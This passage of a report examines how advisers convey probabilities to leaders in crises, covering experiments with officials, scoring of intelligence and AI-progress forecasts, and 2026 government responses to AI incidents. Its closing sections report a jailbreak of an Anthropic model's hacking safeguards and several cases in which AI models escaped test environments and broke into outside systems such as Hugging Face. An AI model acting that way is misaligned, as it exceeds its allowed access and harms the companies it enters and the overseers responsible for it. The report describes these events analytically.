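| Sender rewarded for accuracy | 2.5 points | 8.7 points |
| Sender rewarded for persuading | 12.9 points | 26.1 points |

The difference in the bottom row is partly due to self-selection, because the people who most wanted to exaggerate tended to choose words. Half the receivers knew what their sender stood to gain, but they barely adjusted for it. They would have done better to move their guesses back by about 6 points after a number and 16 after a phrase.

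Thaler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 145 academic researchers, who described the results of real policy trials to 66 policymakers in five countries. The researchers chose words over numbers 13% of the time when their reward depended on accuracy and 41% when it depended on making the effect look large. Policymakers' estimates of the effects were 22% higher in the second case. Words seemed to mislead the policymakers more easily than numbers did, but the sample was too small to be sure.

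Advisers may use words without trying to mislead. Analysts are often following official scales when they do so, and unlike these senders, they rarely know the exact probability. But the result gives leaders a good reason to ask for a number, especially from an agency defending its own plan. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs plan had a "fair chance", they were avoiding an argument over the CIA's operation. That might have been harder if they had had to write "30%".

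### Officials who received numbers

The experiments so far concern what people understand and whom they believe. Friedman and colleagues instead tested what national security officials would do. Their participants were 208 students at the US National War College and 199 at Air University, which trains senior officers. Most were American officers at about the rank of colonel or lieutenant colonel, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. The researchers gave the same tests to members of the public online.

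They wanted to examine two common objections to numbers. One is the fear, mentioned earlier, that numbers create "illusions of rigor". The other is that numbers are like a second language to analysts, who will make mistakes with them that they would not make with words.

In the test of the first objection, the War College officials read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. In the rescue scenario, the terrorist group ISIS was holding three American aid workers in Syria and would almost certainly kill them if a raid failed. Roughly half of the officials read the probabilities in words, and the rest read them in numbers.

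| Judgment in the middle version of the scenario | In words | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The hostages are in the suspected compound | Likely | 65% |
| If they are there, soldiers can rescue them alive | Very likely | 80% |
| ISIS will kill or wound American soldiers | Even chance | 50% |
| The raid will kill or wound civilians nearby | Unlikely | 35% |

Other versions made the odds better or worse. For example, the chance that the hostages were in the compound was 80% in the optimistic version and 50% in the pessimistic one. Officials then rated their support for the raid and their support for waiting for more information, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

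Where the format made a clear difference, numbers made people more cautious. Officials who saw numbers were not keener to act or less willing to wait, as they should have been if numbers created an illusion of rigour. Nor did numbers exaggerate their reactions by making good plans look better and bad plans look worse.

| Participants | Scenario | Change in support when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
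| 208 War College officials | All three, all versions | −0.10 (could easily be chance) |
| 208 War College officials | Hostage rescue, middle version | −0.92 |
| 199 Air University officials | Hostage rescue, middle version | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the public | All three, all versions | −0.45 |
| 1,458 members of the public | Hostage rescue, middle version | −0.98 |

The hostage result was the only clear one among the nine combinations of scenario and version tested with the War College officials. With nine chances, at least one such result would turn up by luck more than a third of the time. But the Air University officials saw only that version and reacted in almost the same way, so the effect is probably real for the hostage scenario. There is no good evidence that numbers changed officials' support for the drone strike or the aid to local forces.

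Among the Air University officials, support for waiting to gather more information also rose, from 3.14 with probabilities in words to 4.11 with numbers.

The reason numbers made people cautious is less clear. People who saw numbers may have thought harder about the risks. Anyone who multiplied 65% by 80% would have found that the rescue had only a 52% chance of success, which is hard to see from "likely" and "very likely". Confusion is a poor explanation, because people who saw numbers were, if anything, slightly more confident in their decisions.

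Another possibility is that the words suggested better odds than the numbers that replaced them. Wintle's participants thought "likely" meant 75% on average and "unlikely" meant 22%, while Friedman and colleagues translated them as 65% and 35%. If the officials understood the words as Wintle's participants did, those who read words were considering a raid with about a 60% chance of success and a 22% chance of harming civilians, and those who read numbers were considering a worse one. This would explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because public support also fell clearly in the version where the hostages had an "even chance" of being in the compound, a phrase that people understand well. However, the other probabilities in that version changed format too.

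Either explanation supports giving leaders numbers. If officials supported the raid more because "likely" sounded better than 65%, the word misled them. The experiment also suggests that a figure like "65%" is unlikely to push a leader into acting rashly, particularly if the adviser explains, as in the scenario, that the estimate is subjective and based on incomplete information.

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that it is sometimes right to act on incomplete information rather than wait. Their scenario gave no information about what officials might learn by waiting, or how soon, so nobody could work out whether a delay was worthwhile.

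### Officials who had to produce numbers

The evidence for the second objection was stronger. Friedman and colleagues asked the War College officials and 1,561 members of the public to estimate the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Thirty questions had answers that the researchers could check immediately, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Five were forecasts, such as whether Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would be dead or out of the country within six months. Some participants answered in percentages and the others chose from seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certainly".

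The researchers scored each answer by the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth, so lower scores are better. To compare the formats fairly, they converted each phrase into a number and rounded the percentages to the same set of values. Scores were 14% worse with numbers than with words among officials, and 11% worse among members of the public.

The cause was overconfidence. Officials who used words gave answers averaging 19 points away from 50%, equivalent to saying 69% or 31%. Those who used numbers averaged 26 points away, or 76% and 24%. Under this scoring rule, somebody who says 76% instead of 69% scores better only if they are right more than about 72% of the time, and the officials didn't know enough to justify the extra confidence.

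The phrases may have made people look better calibrated than they were. On the researchers' scale, "remote" covered 0% to 14%. Someone who thought the chance was 10% might have found "remote" too strong and chosen "very unlikely". The researchers would then have scored the answer as more cautious than the person intended. When they scored the phrases by the ranges in the official American scale, the gap among officials fell from 14% to 8%.

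The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the gap. When the researchers left out the worst quarter of officials, the gap fell to 5%, and the better half showed no clear difference between words and numbers. An agency could therefore let its more accurate forecasters use numbers with little risk if it could identify them, which is much easier when analysts have written their past forecasts as numbers.

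Dhami and Mandel argue that training and practice can reduce the drawbacks of numbers, whereas words are inherently vague. Friedman and colleagues also expect trained analysts to do better than their participants did. Some practical experience supports this. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit added a figure out of ten to its judgments. One report, quoted by Wintle and colleagues, called it "very unlikely (1/10)" that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Members of the unit resisted at first because they thought percentages looked like scientific measurements, but they got used to the figures. This account comes from Barnes, who promoted the scheme in the unit.

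The two experiments suggest that a leader in a crisis briefing should hear a number but should ask who produced it. An estimate from an analyst with a good record deserves more weight than an equally precise one from someone estimating a probability for the first time.

### From a questionnaire to a crisis

None of the participants in these experiments had to decide within minutes, received a spoken briefing or made decisions that put lives at stake. Those closest to power were mid-career and senior officials, not heads of government. Participants also had some advantages that leaders lack. The officials in the hostage experiment received every important probability in one list, from analysts who all agreed, whereas Obama heard estimates from 30% to 95% before the Abbottabad raid.

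The findings about how people understand these phrases are the most likely to hold in a crisis. They come from experiments with different countries, scales and subjects, and specialists made the same mistake in a real estimate when they called an invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Time pressure should make people even less likely to look up the official scale. But a leader can interrupt and ask what "unlikely" means, which the participants could not do. The experiments measure how often a phrase misleads people who don't ask, so a confident leader with a patient adviser could avoid much of the misunderstanding.

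The findings about trust are harder to apply. A participant who has met an imaginary adviser once can judge the adviser by little except the last forecast, whereas a president may have worked with the head of an intelligence agency for years and will also consider that person's manner, loyalty and past advice. After a disaster, the exact wording of a warning could matter less than it did in the stock-market experiment, or more if an inquiry quotes it.

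Numbers may not make a real leader more cautious. The officials were rating a plan on a form, and no lives depended on their answers. Members of the public reacted in much the same way, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on military training, but a politician under pressure might still react differently. Obama was given several numerical estimates and still ordered the raid, although we can't tell from one decision what he would have done if the estimates had been in words.

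In all the scenarios, too, the officials had to decide whether to start something risky, and waiting looked like the safe option. At Fukushima, and in Britain in February 2020, waiting was the dangerous choice. Numbers should help in both kinds of crisis if they make leaders weigh the odds more carefully. But if they only make leaders want more information, they could hold up an evacuation or a lockdown when each day of delay means more deaths. Friedman and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out which is happening. One way would be to repeat the experiment with a flood or an epidemic, where the cautious decision is to act.

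## How accurate the experts' probabilities are

The researchers made up the probabilities in the hostage experiment, but in a real briefing they come from experts, and a leader needs to know how accurate such experts usually are. Researchers measure this by collecting many forecasts and scoring each one against what happened.

### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. The scorer counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts the stated probability and squares the result. Here are three invented forecasts by one analyst.

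| Forecast | Stated probability | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The army will cross the border this month | 80% | It did | (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 |
| The government will fall | 30% | It didn't | (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 |
| The ceasefire will hold | 90% | It collapsed | (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 |

The analyst's average score is 0.31. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so the analyst would have done better by giving that answer to all three questions. Two of the three forecasts were on the right side of 50%, but one confident mistake outweighed them. Exaggerating also worsens the score on average. An analyst who correctly believes that something is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.25 for saying 90%.

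The score rewards discrimination as well as calibration. In the example of 100 border alerts at the start of this report, the forecaster who always said 20% would score 0.16, while the one who said 80% for some alerts and 5% for the rest would score 0.07. Both were perfectly calibrated, so the whole difference comes from discrimination.

To look at calibration alone, researchers draw a calibration curve. They group the forecasts by stated probability and plot the share of each group that came true against that probability. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. The curve is flatter than the diagonal if forecasters are overconfident, because events they call 90% likely happen less often than that and events they call 10% likely happen more often, and it is steeper if they are underconfident. Each group has to be large, because in a group of only ten "70%" forecasts, five or nine could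 easily come true by luck.

### Canada's intelligence analysts

The Canadian unit that added figures out of ten to its judgments produced a rare set of real intelligence forecasts that outsiders could score. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of them, made by 15 analysts about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put the figures only in internal drafts, so the officials they wrote for saw just the words.

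The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074, where 0 is perfect and lower is better. Forecasting the base rate every time would have scored 0.240. About 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Barnes had promoted the numerical scheme in the unit, which might raise doubts about the results, but two experts from outside the unit judged the outcomes.

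The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct most of it afterwards by changing 75% to 90%, 25% to 10% and so on, which reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and outcomes from about 13 points to 5. Their correction also changes 90% to 100%, which would be unwise in a crisis. If events the analysts call 90% likely happen 98% of the time, the 2% chance that one doesn't happen may still justify a modest precaution.

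In intelligence, underconfidence is probably less harmful than overconfidence, but an underconfident estimate can still fall on the wrong side of the probability at which a leader would act.

The researchers left out about 16% of the forecasts because they contained words such as "could" or "might", which they considered too vague to convert into a number. When they counted these as 50%, the average score rose to 0.097, which is still good. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted the wording of 2,013 forecasts into numbers. It again found good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence, and easy topics did not explain the result.

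### Scoring reports that contain no numbers

Most agencies don't record numerical probabilities, so somebody has to supply them before the forecasts can be scored. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, did this for 41 US intelligence reports. They give a made-up example of a typical passage, in which analysts write that a country will be "more at risk of widespread internal violence" and that they "cannot rule out" one group confronting another's militia. To score this, somebody must decide what counts as violence, set a deadline and work out what probability the writers meant. Stastny and Lehner turned the passage into a question about whether the two groups will clash before a fixed date, with at least 100 deaths in one week.

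They wrote 99 such questions and asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and estimate the probability each report implied. For 83 of the questions, at least two analysts gave estimates, and on 22 of those their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. When the analysts thought a report implied a chance of around 70%, the event happened only a third of the time.

Stastny and Lehner compared readers' estimates of what the reports meant with a prediction market inside the US intelligence agencies, where staff bet points on events and the price serves as a probability. The market's probabilities missed the outcome by 30 percentage points on average, and the readers' estimates by 42.

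Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objects that this doesn't show the market to be better than the reports. The readers had given their own forecasts just before interpreting each report, and their interpretations tended to follow their own views. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, close to the market's 0.188, but their interpretations scored 0.252, about the same as answering 50% every time. The error could therefore come from converting the reports into probabilities, not from the analysts' judgment. This is a good objection to the comparison, but the problem remains for a leader, who has to make the same conversion with less time and experience.

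The explanations in the reports seemed useful even when the forecasts were not. On 37 occasions, a reader moved their own forecast in the opposite direction from the one they thought the report implied, and 32 times this made it more accurate. This supports Kent's "poets" on the value of explanation.

### Two thousand officials

Friedman got a much worse result from 1,894 officials at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023. Each official assessed 30 to 40 statements, estimating the chance that each one was true. Most of the statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

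Statements that the officials called 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they called 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, which is worse than they would have got by answering 50% to everything. They gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Earlier experiments had suggested that producing numbers makes people more overconfident, but these officials were also overconfident when they used words, and statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

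Friedman also found that the officials were too ready to believe whatever a question suggested. He asked half of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs of questions they added up to 110%. A leader who asks "How likely is it that this is an attack?" may therefore hear a higher figure than the evidence supports, and would do well to ask for the chance of an accident too.

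### Why the results differ

The Canadian analysts wrote about countries they specialised in and chose which forecasts to make, while Friedman's officials had to answer whatever he asked. People are usually more overconfident about harder questions, so his choice of questions may have made the officials look more overconfident, though he found overconfidence in almost every part of the survey.

The two groups also worked differently. The Canadians normally consulted other experts and knew they might have to defend their forecasts to sceptical readers, and a manager had the final say on every forecast. The officials answered quickly and alone, and nobody would act on their answers. Feedback may also have mattered. Managers and colleagues told the Canadians when an argument looked weak, whereas every class of officials Friedman surveyed told him that getting scores for their probability judgments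 was new to them.

Nobody has tested these explanations by randomly assigning analysts to work with or without review. Review alone is unlikely to be enough, because National Intelligence Estimates are heavily reviewed and some of their judgments have still been overconfident. Friedman cites a study by Nicholas Miller of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in those estimates. The judgments were quite overconfident at first but improved over time.

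A crisis adviser who answers on the spot is working more like Friedman's officials, even if the subject is familiar. Friedman recommends treating something that seems likely as closer to 60% than 90%, including when the judgment is someone else's. This would be a mistake with the Canadian forecasts, because events those analysts called 90% likely happened more than 90% of the time. Before adjusting a number, a leader should ask whether it came from a reviewed assessment or from somebody's first impression.

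Brief training can reduce overconfidence. Friedman showed randomly chosen officials a calibration curve from earlier classes and an explanation of how overconfident those classes had been. They spent an average of two minutes on it and scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Nearly all of the improvement came from less extreme answers. The trained group still scored worse than 0.25, and Friedman could not test whether the effect lasted.

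Longer training also seems to help. The Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) covers the tournament's first two years, when volunteers made more than 150,000 forecasts of 199 events. Training in probability and working in a team that shared information were among the best predictors of accuracy.

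### What rounding costs

An expert may also know more than a phrase can express. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy is lost when forecasts are made less precise, using 888,328 forecasts from the same tournament. They divided the range from 0 to 100% into a few categories, replaced each forecast with the middle of its category and recalculated the Brier scores. With two categories, for example, both 55% and 98% become 75%.

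| Categories | Comparable wording | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, "superforecasters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "We judge that…" | 31% | 562% |
| 3 | Low, moderate or high confidence | 12% | 236% |
| 7 | The official American scale | 0.7% | 6% |

Superforecasters, the top 2% of participants each year, lost the most accuracy when their forecasts were rounded into categories, because they could distinguish between probabilities that the categories combined. Their percentage losses look large partly because their errors were so small to begin with. A forecast of 98% that comes true has a squared error of 0.0004, and replacing it with 75% raises the error to 0.0625.

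On this evidence, the American scale loses very little accuracy if the reader knows each range and assumes the middle of it, but most readers don't. If the true chance is 30%, an analyst who says so will average a Brier score of 0.210 over many such forecasts. A reader who correctly decodes "unlikely" as 32.5% will average 0.211. One who takes it to mean 48%, as people in one of the stock-price experiments did on average, will average 0.242. Misunderstanding the word adds about fifty times as much to the score as rounding 30% to the middle of the range.

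### Forecasts of what AI can do

In an AI emergency, leaders will want to know what the system can do. Researchers have scored few answers that experts gave to this question at short notice, but they have scored forecasts of AI progress, and most forecasters underestimated that progress.

In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the first 38 questions with known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and the experts 8.6%. Those forecasts would have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Across this question and three about tests of language models,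 the superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

All four outcomes depended on how fast one technology improved, so the errors were closer to one mistake than to four separate ones. The participants expected too much progress in clean hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not sceptical about technology in general. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that extended existing trends.

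Predictions in a year-ahead survey were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the results with the predictions of 421 people, many of whom were early in AI careers and expected fast progress.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems solved | 40% | 40.7% |
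| Real software problems fixed | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional hacking challenges solved | 62% | 82% |
| Will OpenAI raise its rating of biological, chemical and nuclear risk to "high"? | 30% chance | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The experts were nearly right about research and mathematics, but they underestimated the models at hacking and at helping people make weapons, the abilities a government would worry about most. Some had assumed that companies would avoid publishing alarming hacking scores, and many doubted that a model could give useful help with weapons to people with only basic training. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later, so a leader could not have found a better adviser just by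 asking when they expected it.

In 2026 some forecasts were out of date within weeks. The research group METR measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, counted in the hours a human expert would need. In April an expert panel began forecasting the longest task that any model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3.1 hours three days before the survey closed.

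The same panel had earlier given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, or about 4% a year if spread evenly (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks proofs by computer, certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

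Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Superforecasters may have done badly because they assumed that little would change, which works well in politics but not for a technology improving this fast.

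Some people overestimated AI progress instead. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. *2025 in AI predictions* finds that notable public predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, though people who make such predictions are more likely to expect a lot from it. A leader therefore can't simply raise every expert's estimate of what an AI system can do.

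These forecasts were about future systems, whereas an expert in an emergency would judge one that already exists. That should be easier, but the expert may have only old test results to go on. The best score on the hacking challenges rose from 35% to 82% in about a year, so an expert who relied on last year's results would have badly underestimated a new model. Even a recent test can leave a lot of uncertainty. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a METR researcher explains that one new model could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. An expert who says that a model "probably can't" do something should add when somebody last tested it and how hard they tried.

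An emergency would also depend on how companies, rival governments and the public reacted. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI's technical progress have done much worse on politics and culture. (AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, but researchers have yet to learn how well this carries over to other kinds.)

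### Too few crises to score

Almost all the scored questions were routine, and the forecasters usually had time to think and update their forecasts. In the data that Friedman, Baker and colleagues used, the average forecast was made 76 days before the question closed.

Scoring crisis forecasts in the same way would take far more crises than any adviser lives through. An adviser might say "90%" in ten crises and be right in eight. A calibrated adviser would be right eight times or fewer about 26% of the time. An adviser whose "90%" forecasts come true only 60% of the time would be right eight times or more about 17% of the time. Ten crises, which is more than most leaders face, would therefore not show clearly which kind of adviser this was.

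The practical alternative is to score advisers on their everyday forecasts. Tetlock found that forecasting skill was fairly consistent over time, so a good record is a reason to listen to an adviser. But the Canadian analysts were more underconfident when a forecast was important to policymakers, so an adviser who is well calibrated on ordinary questions might become too cautious in a crisis, and their everyday record would not show this.

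## AI incidents that reached governments in 2026

In April 2026 US officials called in the heads of Wall Street banks because the AI company Anthropic had built a model that was unusually good at hacking. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models within hours. The June decision is the clearest case so far of an AI emergency, in which the behaviour or misuse of an AI system forces a government to decide within hours or days. Much of what officials heard is still secret, and many accounts of their conversations come from unnamed people on one side or the other.

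### The warning about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, so they could repair their software before hackers had anything similar. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Anthropic said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser", and it was already discussing these abilities with US officials.

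On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the bank chiefs in Washington. They wanted the banks to know about "possible future risks" from Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting in a television interview quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

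The phrase "possible future risks" includes no probability, but the banks hardly needed one for their first decision, which was whether to check their software and speed up repairs. Doing so costs a bank far less than a successful attack, so even a small probability of an attack justified it. To decide how much to spend, and by when, the banks needed to know how soon criminals would have a model this good.

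Outsiders could say little about that at first. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, called the model "a step up" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But its researchers could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, the journalist Tom Quinn reported. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who complained that nobody knew under what conditions the model had found the flaws, or how much people had helped.

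In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at "50/50". This number is hard to use because somebody could think one of the model's abilities was real and another exaggerated.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached roughly that conclusion in June. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well models exploit flaws, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In April, 21 organisations reported 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, and in May they reported 262% more, but they had probably also begun to search much harder, since Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million of free use. In curl, a heavily audited program,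 the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Epoch AI also found that some sceptics had based their comparisons on an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners was much better.

The seven-month figure would have been useful to the banks in April. If other developers had kept to the old trend, they would have matched the model around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 allowing for the interval. But Epoch AI published its review nine weeks after the meeting, and relied partly on tests that came out after the first comparisons. The figure also doesn't measure the chance of an attack on a bank, which depends on who obtains such a model and what they try to do with it.

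Policy changed before anyone had established how accurate the warning was. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, although Trump had come to office promising to free AI companies from constraints.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but has strong safeguards against use for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around such safeguards.

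According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They sent him to Bessent. Jassy told him about it but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whether any of them had its own evidence. If they were all passing on Amazon's finding, the six warnings together provided little more evidence than Amazon's alone.

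Accounts differ about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company said the government telephoned at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned only a "national security threat". At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access.

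Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the order contained no details of the concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the administration's side in a post that Tom's Hardware reported. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

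The two sides also disagree about what officials knew before the launch. A source close to Anthropic first told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and that the government had not objected. Two days later, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic claimed the government had explicitly approved the release. An official said in the same article that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and released Fable anyway. Anthropic had said publicly at the launch that some jailbreaks were likely.

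### What "jailbroken" could mean

On that Friday officials had good evidence that somebody had jailbroken Fable. The word covers claims of very different seriousness.

| Claim | Evidence on 12 June | Evidence by 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can get around a safeguard in some cases | Amazon had done it | Anthropic now blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time |
| The technique gives attackers something other models don't | Anthropic denied it, and officials were not persuaded | In Anthropic's tests, many weaker models found the same flaws |
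| One technique unlocks many kinds of attack | No tester had found one | Still none |
| Someone will use a jailbreak of Fable in a serious attack | No public estimate | No public estimate |

The order makes most sense as a response to the last claim, but Amazon's report mainly supported the first. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the report at Anthropic's request. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had got the model to do routine defensive work, which any model must be able to do to help people repair software. Her account calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reviewer. Other experts signed an open letter against the order, but she says they had not read the report, so their support adds little on this point.

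Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) contains stronger evidence. In one case, Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them.

If Anthropic is right, the order could achieve very little. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack over three weeks was 3% with Fable available and 2.9% without it, because most attackers would use another model. A minister who heard only "3%" could assume the order removed that whole risk, and so think it thirty times as useful as it was.

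In the government's defence, officials could not be sure of this on Friday afternoon, and restoring a model is much easier than undoing a successful attack. But they could probably have checked the company's main claim within a day by giving the same code to an older model. The result might well have changed the decision, and Fable had already been public for three days, so waiting another day probably added little risk. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said the government ran its own tests at some point, but did not give the results.

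The jailbreak may not have been the main reason. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had given about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview beyond those the government had approved, and officials suspected one of them of links to China. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that officials were seriously alarmed, and thought they were punishing a company they had been feuding with. If either explanation is right, a clearer estimate of the jailbreak's danger might not have changed much.

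The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic admitted afterwards that the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon and others, it proposed scoring each jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. With the first score, officials would have seen on 12 June exactly what the two sides disagreed about. The scores are not probabilities, and the companies drafting them have a commercial interest in protecting their products.

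The government has published less. In June, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not released the order itself. The administration reportedly finished a framework for advanced models in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change", but did not say what those circumstances would be.

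### Models that entered real systems

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA described the episode in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). The models took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, and OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents were responsible.

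Anyone briefing a minister during those days would have known that the intrusion was large and fast, but not that it came from a test. Based on past experience, an analyst might reasonably have put the chance that criminals or a hostile state were responsible at 95%, and a minister who heard that figure could have started planning a response to a foreign government. Analysts can best guard against a surprise like this by keeping a few per cent for causes that nobody has listed and suggesting easy ways to find them. In this case, someone could have telephoned the AI companies to ask what they were testing.

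More cases emerged over the next seven weeks. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. CNN reported a similar case at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). By September, four leading developers had had incidents of a kind that looked like a freak accident in July.

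The explanation and the number of cases took equally long to emerge. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic said that testers had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. The company judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

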